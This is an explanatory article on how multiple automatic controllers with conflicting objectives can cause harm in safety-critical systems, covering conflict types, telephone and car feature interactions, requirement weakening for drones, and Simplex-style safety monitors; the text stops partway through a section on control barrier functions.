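# Conflicting objectives among several AI controllers in safety-critical systems, and how harm is detected

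## How automatic controllers come into conflict

Automatic controllers come into conflict when they act on the same system and the actions of one spoil the results of another. Power grids, aircraft, mobile networks and sealed crew modules all run under several controllers, each with its own objective, such as holding a temperature, saving energy or keeping delays short. Their combined effect can do damage even when every controller works as designed. This can happen with controllers as simple as two thermostats, but learning systems make the problem more pressing because they put more controllers onto shared equipment and their decision rules are harder to inspect in advance. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes a mobile network in which one controller switches off equipment during quiet hours to save energy while another adds capacity ahead of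 expected traffic. Each action may be right given that controller's objective and data. If the two controllers rely on incompatible assumptions about the network, the result can still be bad, and a more accurate model inside either one would not fix that.

### The parts of a control loop

A controller is a program, device or person that observes a process and acts on it to reach an objective. The controlled process is what the controller acts on, such as the air in a room or the pitch of an aircraft. The controller acts through an actuator (a heater, a brake, a network setting) and receives sensor readings as feedback. The operator is the organisation that runs the whole system and is responsible for it. The human supervisor is the person who watches the controllers and may override them.

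The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a hazard analysis manual, illustrates the loop with a thermostat whose objective is to keep a room within a temperature range. A sensor reports the air temperature, and the thermostat updates its internal model of the room and uses it to compute whether to command warm or cool air. The model matters for conflicts because a controller bases its commands on its model of the process rather than on the process itself. Leveson and Thomas add that when several controllers share a process, each model may also need to include the state of the other controllers. An ordinary thermostat's model does not include other controllers, so the thermostat registers a cooling room in the same way whether a window is open or a second machine is blowing cold air.

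Harm is death, injury or serious damage. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. When a chemical plant releases toxic gas, the release is the hazard, and whether the gas reaches a town depends on the wind. Leveson and Thomas define hazards this way because engineers can control the release but not the wind. A system may also remain in a hazardous state for some time before anyone is harmed, which gives time to detect the hazard.

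A setting is safety-critical when a wrong, late or missing command can bring about a state in which harm is possible. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, discusses a jet engine in which separate adaptive controllers set the inlet guide vanes, the fuel flow and the nozzle area. The main hazard is surge, a violent pulsation of the airflow that can make the engine lose thrust or destroy it, and the risk is greatest when the pilot demands high thrust. Engineers therefore track a safety margin called the surge margin, which is the measured distance between the present state and the limit beyond which harm is possible. In the paper's example, the objective is a surge margin of 6.6 percent in normal flight and 1 percent when the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. The right balance between thrust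 and stability thus changes with the situation, and Kurd and colleagues note that no adaptive controller in the engine can be considered independently of the others.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflict

The usual way to classify conflicts comes from a mobile-network standard by the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, but it fits any system with several controllers.

In a direct conflict, two controllers send different commands to the same actuator or setting. For example, a heating timer closes a radiator valve at 10 p.m., and a phone app set by someone still in the room reopens it. Both commands go to the same valve, so a log of its commands is enough to reveal the conflict. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) describes direct conflicts as the easiest to detect for this reason. It also warns against always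 letting one controller override the other, because a setting between the two demands may serve both better.

In an indirect conflict, the controllers use different actuators that affect the same quantity. A well-documented case occurs in computer rooms and is described in *Make Humidification Adjustments* by ENERGY STAR, a US government energy-efficiency programme. One air-conditioning unit detects damp air, chills it to remove moisture, then reheats it to restore the temperature. A second unit nearby now detects dry air and adds steam, which warms the room, so the second unit has to cool the air as well. The first unit then detects damp air again, and the cycle repeats. Technicians call this "CRAC fighting", where CRAC stands for computer room air conditioner. *Humidity Control in Data Centers* (Sorell and Herrlin, 2017) compares it to controlling a car's speed by pressing the brake and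 the accelerator together.

The two units can conflict even when they have the same target. Relative humidity depends on temperature, which varies across a computer room, so two units a few metres apart can take correct readings that call for opposite actions. Dew point, which measures the actual moisture in the air, is nearly uniform in a well-designed room. After one data centre described by ENERGY STAR switched its controls from relative humidity to dew point, its humidifiers ran 20 percent of the time instead of 80 percent, though some of that reduction may have had nothing to do with conflict between units.

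An implicit conflict is harder to foresee. The controllers have different objectives and different actuators, but they harm each other's results through a link nobody specified. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when car ferries on the coast of Washington state came to a standstill because rental cars could not be driven off. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as parked cars do on every ferry crossing. The device and the ferries both worked as intended, but the ferry operator needed tow trucks to clear the decks.

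Wadud and colleagues put the three kinds into set notation. Let I<sub>a</sub> be the set of settings that controller *a* commands, and P<sub>k</sub> the set of settings known to affect quantity *k*.

- Direct conflict is possible where I<sub>a</sub> and I<sub>b</sub> share a member.
- Indirect conflict is possible where P<sub>k</sub> contains settings that belong to different controllers.
- Implicit conflict shows itself when *k* changes after a change to some setting *p*, although *p* is not in P<sub>k</sub>.

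The first two tests find only possible conflicts, since two controllers that share a valve may go years without sending it conflicting commands. Under the last test, as Wadud and colleagues point out, an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once engineers discover the link and add *p* to P<sub>k</sub>. The machinery has not changed, so whether a conflict is implicit depends partly on the designers' list, and checking that list before operation will not reveal an implicit conflict.

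The term "implicit conflict" has no settled definition. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes the standard's definitions as incomplete and the difference between indirect and implicit conflict as hard to grasp. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) uses "implicit" only for a chain in which one setting alters a second setting, which then alters the result. An engineer might well know of such a chain from the start. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026), like Wadud and colleagues, classifies a conflict as implicit when the observed effect is missing from the known relations. This second definition is more useful for safety because it separates the links a designer can check in advance from those that can be discovered only during operation.

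### Faults, attacks and mistaken beliefs

Conflicting objectives are one of several causes of harm, and the others need different remedies. A fault occurs when a part no longer performs to its specification, such as when a leaking hydraulic line leaves an aircraft without enough braking pressure. In an attack, an adversary blocks a command that the process needs or injects one that endangers it.

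A single controller with no conflicting objective can cause an accident if its model of the process is wrong, even when no part has broken and no one is attacking the system. Leveson and Thomas use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as their example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at landing, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the legs. These sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. The engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements left it out. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces a crash of this kind to the controller's model of the process, which had the spacecraft on the ground while it was still in the air. The command would have been correct if the spacecraft had landed.

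Harm can be attributed to a conflict between controllers if it would occur even when every part works, no intruder has access and every controller has an accurate model of the process it was built to control. It must also be harm that would stop if someone removed one controller or changed its objective. By this test, the rental cars are a case of conflict and the Mars lander is not. The standard protection against faults, a spare for each critical part, is of little help against conflict, because a spare heater controller takes over when the first one fails but does nothing about the cooler working against it.

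Real accidents do not always fit a single category. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical lock to keep the bomb bay door open while he worked in its path. Meanwhile, people in the cockpit commanded the door to close. The lock held the door open, but nothing cancelled the command. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the door closed and killed him. Leveson and Thomas reasonably classify the case under delayed commands, but the delay was deadly only because the cockpit had commanded the door to close while the worker needed it open.

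### Two controllers in a sealed crew module

The ferry passengers could wait for tow trucks. Data-centre staff can stop units from working against each other on humidity by switching off the humidity functions in most of them, as ENERGY STAR recommends. Closed settings, of which a sealed crew module is an extreme example, lack such options. A fixed set of controllers draws on shared resources such as air, power and heat, and neither the people inside nor the controllers can easily leave or disconnect.

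Imagine one with a heater controller that aims at 21 °C and a cooler controller that aims at 20 °C. If *h* is the heater's output and *c* the cooler's, both counted in degrees of effect, the temperature is

T = 20.5 + h − c

Both outputs start at 0 and stay between 0 and 10. At every step, each controller changes its output by 0.2 times its error, the gap between its target and the actual temperature. Engineers call this integral action, and it is common and sensible in a controller that works alone because the output keeps changing until the error is gone.

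The module starts at 20.5 °C, half a degree below the heater controller's target and half a degree above the cooler controller's. Each controller therefore raises its output by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The two changes cancel and the temperature stays at 20.5 °C, so both controllers repeat the increase at each step. Their outputs reach 5 at step 50 and their maximum of 10 at step 100. A thermometer in the cabin shows 20.5 °C throughout, as it would with both machines switched off.

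The drift comes from the gap between the targets. The temperature cancels out when the two changes are added: 0.2 × (21 − T) + 0.2 × (T − 20) = 0.2. The total of the two outputs therefore rises by 0.2 a step at any cabin temperature, until one of them reaches a limit. If the targets were two degrees apart, the total would rise twice as fast.

*Split parallel control* (Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad, 2025) describes a simulation of a similar system. Two controllers with targets of 50 and 52 acted on one quantity, which stayed at 51 while one output fell and the other rose. At about time 80 the falling output reached zero, and the remaining controller took the quantity to 52. Practitioners say that such controllers are "fighting", which is possible because infinitely many pairs of outputs produce the same reading. Forsman and colleagues regard the effect as useful when engineers plan for it.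 A house can have cheap hot-water heating set to 23 °C and costly electric heating set to 22 °C, so that the electric heater starts only when the hot water has reached its limit. Both of those actuators heat, and their order is deliberate, whereas nobody planned an order for the crew module. Fighting can also cause sustained oscillation. With aggressively tuned controllers, the simulated system still settled when the targets were 50 and 52, but it oscillated without stopping when they were 50 and 51.

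Suppose equipment in the module then adds enough heat to make the temperature jump by 2 °C, to 22.5 °C. If this happens at step 50, both controllers can respond. The temperature is 1.5 °C above the heater controller's target, so the heater controller lowers its output by 0.3. It is 2.5 °C above the cooler controller's target, so the cooler controller raises its output by 0.5. The first correction is 0.8 °C. If the same load arrives after step 100, the cooler is already at its limit, so only the heater can respond, and the first correction is 0.3 °C.

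| Steps after the heat load | Load arrives at step 50 | Load arrives after step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.50 °C | 22.50 °C |
| 1 | 21.70 °C | 22.20 °C |
| 2 | 21.22 °C | 21.96 °C |
| 3 | 20.93 °C | 21.77 °C |
| 5 | 20.66 °C | 21.49 °C |

In the late case the temperature settles at 21 °C instead of returning to 20.5 °C, because the heater controller has no error left at 21 °C. The heater is then at 8.5 and the cooler still at 10. If the heater jams at 10 after step 100, the cooler has nothing in reserve and the cabin stays at 22.5 °C. A heater jammed at 5 at step 50 would leave the cooler with 5 degrees in reserve, enough to bring the cabin down to 20 °C. The thermometer gave the same reading just before the load in both cases, so nobody could have told from it which module they were in.

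Swapping the two targets removes the problem. With the heater set to 20 °C and the cooler to 21 °C, both outputs stay at 0 in the undisturbed module. Sorell and Herrlin call such a range, in which neither machine needs to act, a dead band. The first correction to the heat load would again be only 0.3 °C, so the dead band does not speed up the response. But the two machines together would produce only 0.3 units of output, compared with 19.7 in the saturated module, and the cooler would have 9.7 units in reserve.

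Three questions are central to the history of such systems, from telephone features in the 1980s to the language-model agents of 2026 (language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps). One is which command takes effect when commands conflict. Engineers use the term arbitration for the rule or mechanism that decides this. The crew module has no arbitration, and the lock on the bomb bay door provided only partial arbitration.

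Each of the two controllers in the module has its own output on record. Comparing these records would show the drift within a few steps, but only if someone looks at both.

Finally, it can be unclear who is responsible for how the controllers work together. The suppliers of the heater and the cooler can each show that their machine worked toward the temperature ordered, 21 °C for the heater and 20 °C for the cooler, and neither contract has to mention the other machine. Responsibility can be unclear even between people who know of each other. Leveson and Thomas write that US aviation rules split certain decisions about a flight 50/50 between the pilots and the airline's operations centre, and that confusion over who was deciding has already led to accidents.

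## Conflicts between features in telephones, cars and drones, from the 1980s

Engineers first identified such conflicts in telephone networks, as Turner and Magill (2013) recount in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*. From the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges let telephone companies offer optional functions on top of the basic call. Zave (1999) calls each of these functions a feature in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*. A feature that issues commands is a controller, and engineers call its objective a requirement.

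Call waiting alerts a subscriber who is already on the phone to a second call and lets them answer it. Call forwarding on busy sends the second call to another number. Each feature works well alone, but they conflict directly when one subscriber has both, because the exchange must either forward the second call or keep it at the busy line. This problem was known as feature interaction by July 1989, the date Keck and Kuehn give for a London conference paper by Bowen and colleagues, *The Feature Interaction Problem in Telecommunications Systems*.

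Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, put the problem in symbols. Features F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> meet requirements R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> when each runs alone, but

F<sub>1</sub> ⊕ F<sub>2</sub> ⊭ R<sub>1</sub> ∧ R<sub>2</sub>

The sign ⊕ means that the features run together, ⊭ means "does not meet", and ∧ means "and". F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> can each pass all their tests in isolation, because the failure appears only when they run together.

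Some conflicts arose because telephones could send few signals. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) describes the "flash", a brief press of the hook switch. Three-way calling used it to get a dial tone for a second call, then to join the two calls, then to drop the last person added. Call waiting used it to switch between callers. When both features were active, a flash was ambiguous, so the network software usually switched one feature off.

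Two copies of the same feature can also conflict. Zave describes a feature called Call ASAP, which waits until two people are both free and then connects them. Suppose Alice and Bob each activate it to reach the other while Alice is on the phone. When both lines become free, both copies start calling at about the same time, and neither can reach both people. Both copies wait a short time and try again, with the same result, even though both phones are free between attempts.

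Zave argues that many feature interactions are useful and that the line between good and bad ones is often subjective. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, a call for Alice should go on to Carol. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, and Carol is Bob's secretary but not Alice's, the call should stop at Bob's office. The forwarding settings are the same in both cases, so no rule based on the settings alone can handle both correctly.

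### How the number of combinations grows

Griffeth examined eight common telephone features, which form 28 pairs. Twenty of those pairs had specified interactions, and some interacted in more than one way, for a total of 37 interactions.

With *n* features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The number of combinations of two or more features is 2<sup>n</sup> − n − 1, which roughly doubles with each feature added. In *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, Bocovich and Atlee describe the number of potential interactions as exponential.

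| Features | Pairs | Triples | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 247 |
| 15 | 105 | 455 | 32,752 |
| 94 | 4,371 | 134,044 | about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

Checking every pair of features for conflicts can miss a conflict among three. For example, if three machines each need 4 kW from a 10 kW supply, any two can run together, but all three would need 12 kW.

Telephone engineers nevertheless worked out the interactions between features largely one pair at a time. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, calls it "a significant task" to determine how a new feature should interact with the existing ones. In its example, a caller can use automatic callback on a busy person who has the call waiting feature only if that person already has another call waiting. Such rules could differ even between models of telephone. According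 to *Call Waiting/Internal Call Waiting*, a manual entry for an office exchange, a busy analog telephone with a call already waiting forwards further calls to the attendant, but the manufacturer's own telephones do not if they have a call waiting key.

Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, sorted the available approaches into avoidance, detection and resolution, and judged them all to be partial solutions.

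### Dependencies between features in a car

Carmakers kept functions largely independent until software began to link them. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, measured the extent of these links at BMW, in the driving-dynamics and driver-assistance functions planned for a future sports utility vehicle. These comprised 94 features built from 325 small software functions, and one such function could serve several features.

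The researchers counted feature B as dependent on feature A if a function belonging to A sent data to a function belonging to B. They did not count two features that merely shared a function, because they could not tell from the design whether one affected the other. A program applied the rule to BMW's design database and found 1,451 dependencies, about a sixth of the one-way links possible among 94 features. Of these features, 81 (86.2 percent) depended on at least one other. Only 9 had no links, while one feature influenced 53 others. Vogelsang had earlier found a similar pattern in a truck, where at least 69 percent of 55 features depended on or influenced another.

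The researchers then showed a sample of the dependencies to four BMW experts, each responsible for between 12 and 46 features. The experts had not known about 58 percent of these dependencies, but found a sensible explanation for most of those once they looked at the signals involved. The paper gives the sample size as 89 in one place and 100 in another, and only four people from one company took part. The exact percentage therefore matters less than the finding that specialists did not know about many of the dependencies in their own area.

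The 85 percent includes features that exchange data in order to cooperate, so it is not a rate of conflict. The study did not count how many of the 1,451 dependencies could cause harm. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann acknowledge that it could also miss conflicts that pass through the physical world. The heater and cooler controllers in the crew module, for example, exchange no data, so they would be classed as independent under this method. *Investigating and Coordinating Safety-critical Feature Interactions in Automotive Systems Using Simulation* (2017) addresses such physical links by simulating car features first in isolation and then together.

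### Choosing a command while the system runs

Since nobody can check every combination in advance, engineers also need arbitration that works during operation. The oldest method is a fixed priority. Zave describes a telephone exchange in which every feature for busy lines has a rank, and only the highest-ranked active one takes effect. *Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions* gives the example of a car in which emergency braking might always take priority. A fixed priority is fast and predictable, but it completely overrides the lower-ranked feature.

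Bocovich and Atlee instead give each output variable its own rule, so developers don't have to write one for every pair of features. For acceleration, the rule might be to use the lowest value that any feature requests. However, the safest value depends on the situation. Low acceleration is cautious behind a slow lorry but dangerous when another car is about to hit from behind. Variables also affect one another, since a steering angle that is safe at one speed may cause a skid at another. Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee extended the method to such coupled variables in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (2016) and simulated 15 car features with rules for three outputs. They report smooth and continuous commands, which is desirable in steering and braking but does not by itself make the commands safe.

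*Property-Driven Runtime Resolution* describes another method, which judges each command against a requirement on the whole system, such as keeping a minimum distance from other cars. The method carries out the command most likely to meet that requirement, so the preferred feature can change from moment to moment. Someone must still write a requirement that covers everything that matters.

Chu and colleagues call all these methods "winner-takes-all". They object that a car may need to avoid an obstacle and also stay in its lane, and that discarding either command could be unsafe. They propose temporarily weakening one or both requirements until a single course of action can meet both. In the notation above, R<sub>1</sub> becomes a less demanding R<sub>1</sub>′ such that F<sub>1</sub> ⊕ F<sub>2</sub> ⊨ R<sub>1</sub>′ ∧ R<sub>2</sub>. To do this automatically, a program needs requirements written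 in a form that measures how far the system falls short of them.

### Signal Temporal Logic and robustness

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as altitude or battery charge. Its two main time operators are "always", written □, and "eventually", written ◇, each with a time interval. The requirement that a drone stay above 5 metres from second 0 to second 2 reads

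□<sub>[0,2]</sub> (altitude − 5 > 0)

STL evaluates each requirement as true or false and also gives it a robustness value, which is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it does not. For a simple condition, this value is the distance from the threshold. For "always", it is the smallest value in the interval, and for "eventually", it is the largest. Two requirements joined by "and" take the smaller of their values.

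Chu and colleagues use the example of a drone that flies at 6, 3 and 5.5 metres at seconds 0, 1 and 2. Relative to the 5-metre threshold, its heights are 1, −2 and 0.5 metres. The smallest value is −2, so the drone violates the requirement by 2 metres at its worst moment.

A program can weaken an STL requirement by moving the threshold, shortening the interval of an "always", or lengthening the interval of an "eventually". Chu and colleagues measure the weakening by how much robustness increases. The comparison below applies several versions of the requirement to the same flight.

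| Requirement | Robustness | Degree of weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 m from 0 to 2 s | −2 | 0 |
| Above 5 m from 0 to 1 s | −2 | 0 |
| Above 5 m at 0 s only | 1 | 3 |
| Above 2 m from 0 to 2 s | 1 | 3 |

The last two versions are weakened to the same degree, but one still keeps the drone 2 metres up for the whole interval, while the other allows it to hit the ground after the first instant. An optimiser that uses only this measure ranks the two equally, so the designer has to exclude the less safe one.

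Robustness also does not reflect how long a violation lasts. A drone at 3 metres in all three readings would also score −2. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* that ordinary STL cannot express the total time a condition holds within an interval. They add an operator that sums this time and apply it to a small power grid and an artificial pancreas.

### The organ-delivery drone

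Chu and colleagues' main example is a drone carrying a donated organ between two hospitals. One feature, the delivery planner, must fly the drone fast enough to meet the delivery deadline. Another, the safe landing feature, must land the drone at the nearest suitable place once the battery falls below 10 percent. Turbulence drains the battery faster than expected, so the landing feature commands a landing while the planner, which has no information about the landing feature, keeps commanding flight towards the hospital.

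If landing always takes priority, the drone comes down safely but the organ may expire, whereas if delivery takes priority, the battery may run out in the air. Lowering the landing threshold from 10 to 5 percent charge could let the drone reach the hospital, but would increase the risk of the battery running out. The drone might also fly more slowly to save power, in which case it would arrive somewhat late but the threshold would only have to drop to 8 percent.

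A program called the resolver chooses among such options. It starts when a detector finds that two features are commanding changes to the same part of the environment, here the drone's next movement. This test would not catch an implicit conflict. The resolver receives the conflicting requirements, the readings so far and a model that predicts how each command will change the drone's position, speed and battery. It then looks for the weakening amounts θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> and the sequence of commands *a* that

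minimise Δ<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>) + Δ<sub>2</sub>(θ<sub>2</sub>)

where Δ<sub>1</sub> and Δ<sub>2</sub> are the degrees of weakening of the two requirements. The solution must satisfy several constraints:

- the past matches the recorded readings
- every predicted state follows from the previous state and command according to the model
- both weakened requirements hold over the recorded and predicted readings together
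- neither weakening exceeds the maximum that the user has set

This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve it. The resolver computes the weakened requirements and the commands together, so it produces a flight plan that meets those requirements, provided the model is right.

For example, suppose the battery is at 10 percent and loses 1 percentage point a minute, the hospital is 4 minutes away, the delivery requirement is fixed and the user allows no threshold below 5 percent. The drone will arrive with 6 percent. A threshold of 7 percent would force it to land on the way, and 5 percent would relax the battery requirement more than necessary, so the resolver sets the threshold at 6 percent. If the battery loses 2 points a minute, the problem has no solution, because the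 drone would need a threshold of 2 percent, which is below the user's limit.

The objective adds two degrees of weakening that may have different units, such as metres and percentage points, without weighting them. Expressing a distance in centimetres instead of metres could therefore change which requirement is weakened.

### What the simulations found

Chu and colleagues built the resolver on PX4, an open-source autopilot, and tested it only in simulation. The thresholds in the organ-delivery tests were higher than in the example. The drone had to begin landing below 40 percent, and the resolver could lower this threshold to 20 percent. It could not weaken the delivery requirement. The researchers generated 25 random scenarios and ran each four times: once with fixed priority for landing, once with fixed priority for delivery, and twice with weakening. The two runs with weakening used different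 fallback commands.

They did the same with a surveillance drone that had to stay inside a boundary while another drone chased it. It had to keep more than 10 metres from the chaser. If it came within 20 metres of the boundary, it had to be more than 20 metres away again within a second. The resolver could reduce either distance to 2 metres.

In both cases, weakening gave a higher average robustness across the two original requirements than fixed priority did. This supported the study's first hypothesis, though the measure favours compromise. Under fixed priority, one requirement is fully enforced and the other is ignored, and the large violation of the ignored requirement lowers the average. In the organ scenarios, the average was negative under both methods because a drone cannot land and keep flying at the same time.

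The results did not support the second hypothesis, that weakening would better guarantee the minimum requirements. In the worst organ-delivery run, weakening kept the landing feature within its minimum, while fixed priority failed to. But in the worst surveillance run, the value for the boundary requirement fell to −22.26 under weakening and −46.26 under fixed priority. If these values are in metres, as the formula implies, the drone ended up about 2 metres beyond the boundary under weakening and about 26 under fixed priority. If there were a wall at the boundary, the drone would have crashed in either case. Chu and colleagues conclude that fixed priority may be better when one particular requirement is critical.

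The resolver took 0.28 seconds on average, within the autopilot's 0.5-second control cycle, and the researchers noticed no delay. They ran it on a computer with a six-core processor and 32 GB of memory, and they warn that more limited hardware or a more complex system could slow it down. For a safety-critical controller, the slowest case matters more than the average, because a correct command may be useless if it arrives after the cycle has ended.

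### When a safety requirement may give way

Chu and colleagues restrict the method to measurable, equally important requirements that can be temporarily weakened. They exclude emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable. The landing threshold is a harder case because it is a safety margin. A drone keeps charge in reserve for events such as turbulence, and in the example turbulence is the reason for lowering the threshold. Using the reserve this way can be reasonable, but it leaves less charge for a second gust.

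The user sets the cap on weakening before the flight. Chu and colleagues set it at 5 percent in their example because a lower threshold might be unsafe, but their method does not provide a way to calculate it. The cap must also allow for errors in the model, which predicts a single future for each sequence of commands. In the case with 4 minutes to go, a battery that loses 1.3 points a minute instead of 1 would be at 4.8 percent on arrival, below the cap, instead of the 6 percent the resolver had planned for. The drone's operator would therefore need to justify the cap with tests of the battery and the model, and should not leave it to whoever configures the software.

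A system that temporarily weakens a requirement also needs a rule for restoring it. Chu, Koe and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, add a recovery step that tightens requirements again when conditions improve. In their example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must regain sight of it within 5 seconds of losing it. In murky water the limit can rise to 15 seconds, and it returns towards 5 as the water clears. Checking continuously whether the original requirement is achievable would take too much computation, so the system adjusts only after designated events, such as a thruster failure or better visibility, and would not respond to a change outside that list.

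Wu and Lyu (2026) question whether conflicting requirements should be relaxed as little as possible. In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, they study self-driving cars that stop when their requirements conflict. Stopping can also do harm, and they cite news reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. Their method first finds the smallest total relaxation that allows the car to act. It then permits a somewhat larger relaxation and searches for actions that reduce the risk to one road user without raising it for another.

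In one simulation, a car waits at a red light while an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. With the smallest relaxation of the traffic rule, the waiting car moves slightly into an emergency lane. With the refined solution, it moves further into the lane and accelerates, which breaks the rule by more but gets the car out of danger sooner. Wu and Lyu tested only two scenarios, so this is an illustration, but one counterexample is enough to show that the smallest relaxation is not always the safest.

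The method also depends on which requirements the designer classes as negotiable. In both scenarios the only fixed requirement is that the car stay in the drivable area, while the distances to a pedestrian and a cyclist are negotiable. Risk is the product of collision probability, severity and the vulnerability of the other party, and severity grows with the other party's mass. If the same maximum severity scales both scores, as the notation suggests, Wu and Lyu's values give a collision with a 5,000 kg ambulance nearly six times the risk of one with a 70 kg pedestrian at the same speed and probability. Using these scores to choose between the two collisions would favour hitting the pedestrian, which is indefensible. The search for better actions limits this effect because it compares risks separately for each road user and never adds them.

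Some conflicts can be found before the system runs. *STLSat* (2026) presents a program that checks whether any behaviour could satisfy all the STL requirements in a set and, if none could, can identify the ones that conflict. If the crew module's heater contract requires the temperature to stay above 20.7 °C and the cooler contract requires it to stay below 20.3 °C, such a check would reject the pair. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) still describes efficient checking as an important open problem, and *STLSat* notes a lack of mature solvers. Even a perfect solver would pass the drone's two requirements, because the drone can meet both on a calm day. They conflict only when the battery drains too fast.

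If no permitted weakening resolves a conflict during operation, the drone resolver of Chu and colleagues carries out one of the conflicting commands. The method then acts as a fixed priority rule in the situations with the least margin left, so the designer still has to decide in advance which feature takes priority. Sometimes neither command is safe, as when a drone over a crowded street can neither land there nor reach the hospital. The system then needs another option, such as a safety controller that can take over from both features.

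## Safety monitors that can take over a controller, from the 1990s

The best-known design for taking over a controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It lets engineers use a capable controller that nobody has been able to verify, because a simpler, verified controller can replace it before it causes harm. A runtime monitor decides when to switch. Monitors of this kind check a system during operation and may warn, block or take over.

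A monitor can stop a conflict between controllers from causing an accident, but it is also a controller, so it can conflict with the others.

### The Simplex architecture

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe three parts. The advanced controller does the normal work and may be a neural network or other software too complex to verify. The backup controller has safety as its only objective, and engineers prove in advance that it can keep the system safe from a known set of states. The decision module chooses between the two in every control cycle:

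1. It reads the state of the system.
2. It computes the worst state that the system could reach by the next cycle.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there, the advanced controller stays in charge.
4. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.
5. Once the system has regained a larger margin, the module returns control to the advanced controller.

The safety monitor must switch to the backup controller before the system breaks a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time. A state is called recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor has to make the switch while the system is still in a recoverable state.

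Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the command. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so the backup controller must take over at least 50 m from the obstacle. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the car moves 2 m between checks even without accelerating, so the module must switch to the backup controller at any distance below 52 m.

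If the advanced controller also regained control at 52 m, the car could switch rapidly between its two controllers. Mehmood and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the extra margin for the return. With a factor of 5, a car travelling at 20 m/s would return to the advanced controller only if the obstacle were more than 60 m away. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also requires the vehicle to be stable before the advanced controller resumes.

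The proof of safety holds only if the brakes, the delay and the distance reading are as good as the engineers assumed. The values below are for a car whose backup controller takes over when the sensor reads exactly 50 m.

| Error in the assumptions | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|
| None | 0 m/s |
| Sensor reads 5 m too far | 7.1 m/s |
| Brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 8.9 m/s |
| Delay is 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 10 m/s |

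Hobbs and colleagues recommend building such uncertainty into the model. To allow for all three errors, the backup controller would have to take over at 75 m, so the car would brake for many obstacles that the advanced controller could have handled. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in switching rules that engineers compute in advance, and notes that some newer designs combine several backup controllers to make the system less cautious.

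Simplex also needs the backup controller and the decision module to run correctly in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If all three parts share a computer and its operating system crashes, the backup controller and decision module fail along with the advanced controller.

In return, a more complex advanced controller does not make the proof harder, and engineers don't have to repeat it after each software update. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) also drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance. Checks during operation replace that proof, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the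 controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the advanced controller entirely. A control barrier function instead restricts its commands little by little as the system approaches a limit. Engineers define a function h(x) of the system's state x that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative elsewhere. They then allow only commands that satisfy

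dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the limit but prevents it from falling at the limit, where h = 0, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. The function h is valid only if the actuators can carry out at least one permitted command in every state.

For the car, ignoring the brake delay, h can be the distance *d* to the obstacle minus the braking distance at speed *v*:

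h = d − v²/10

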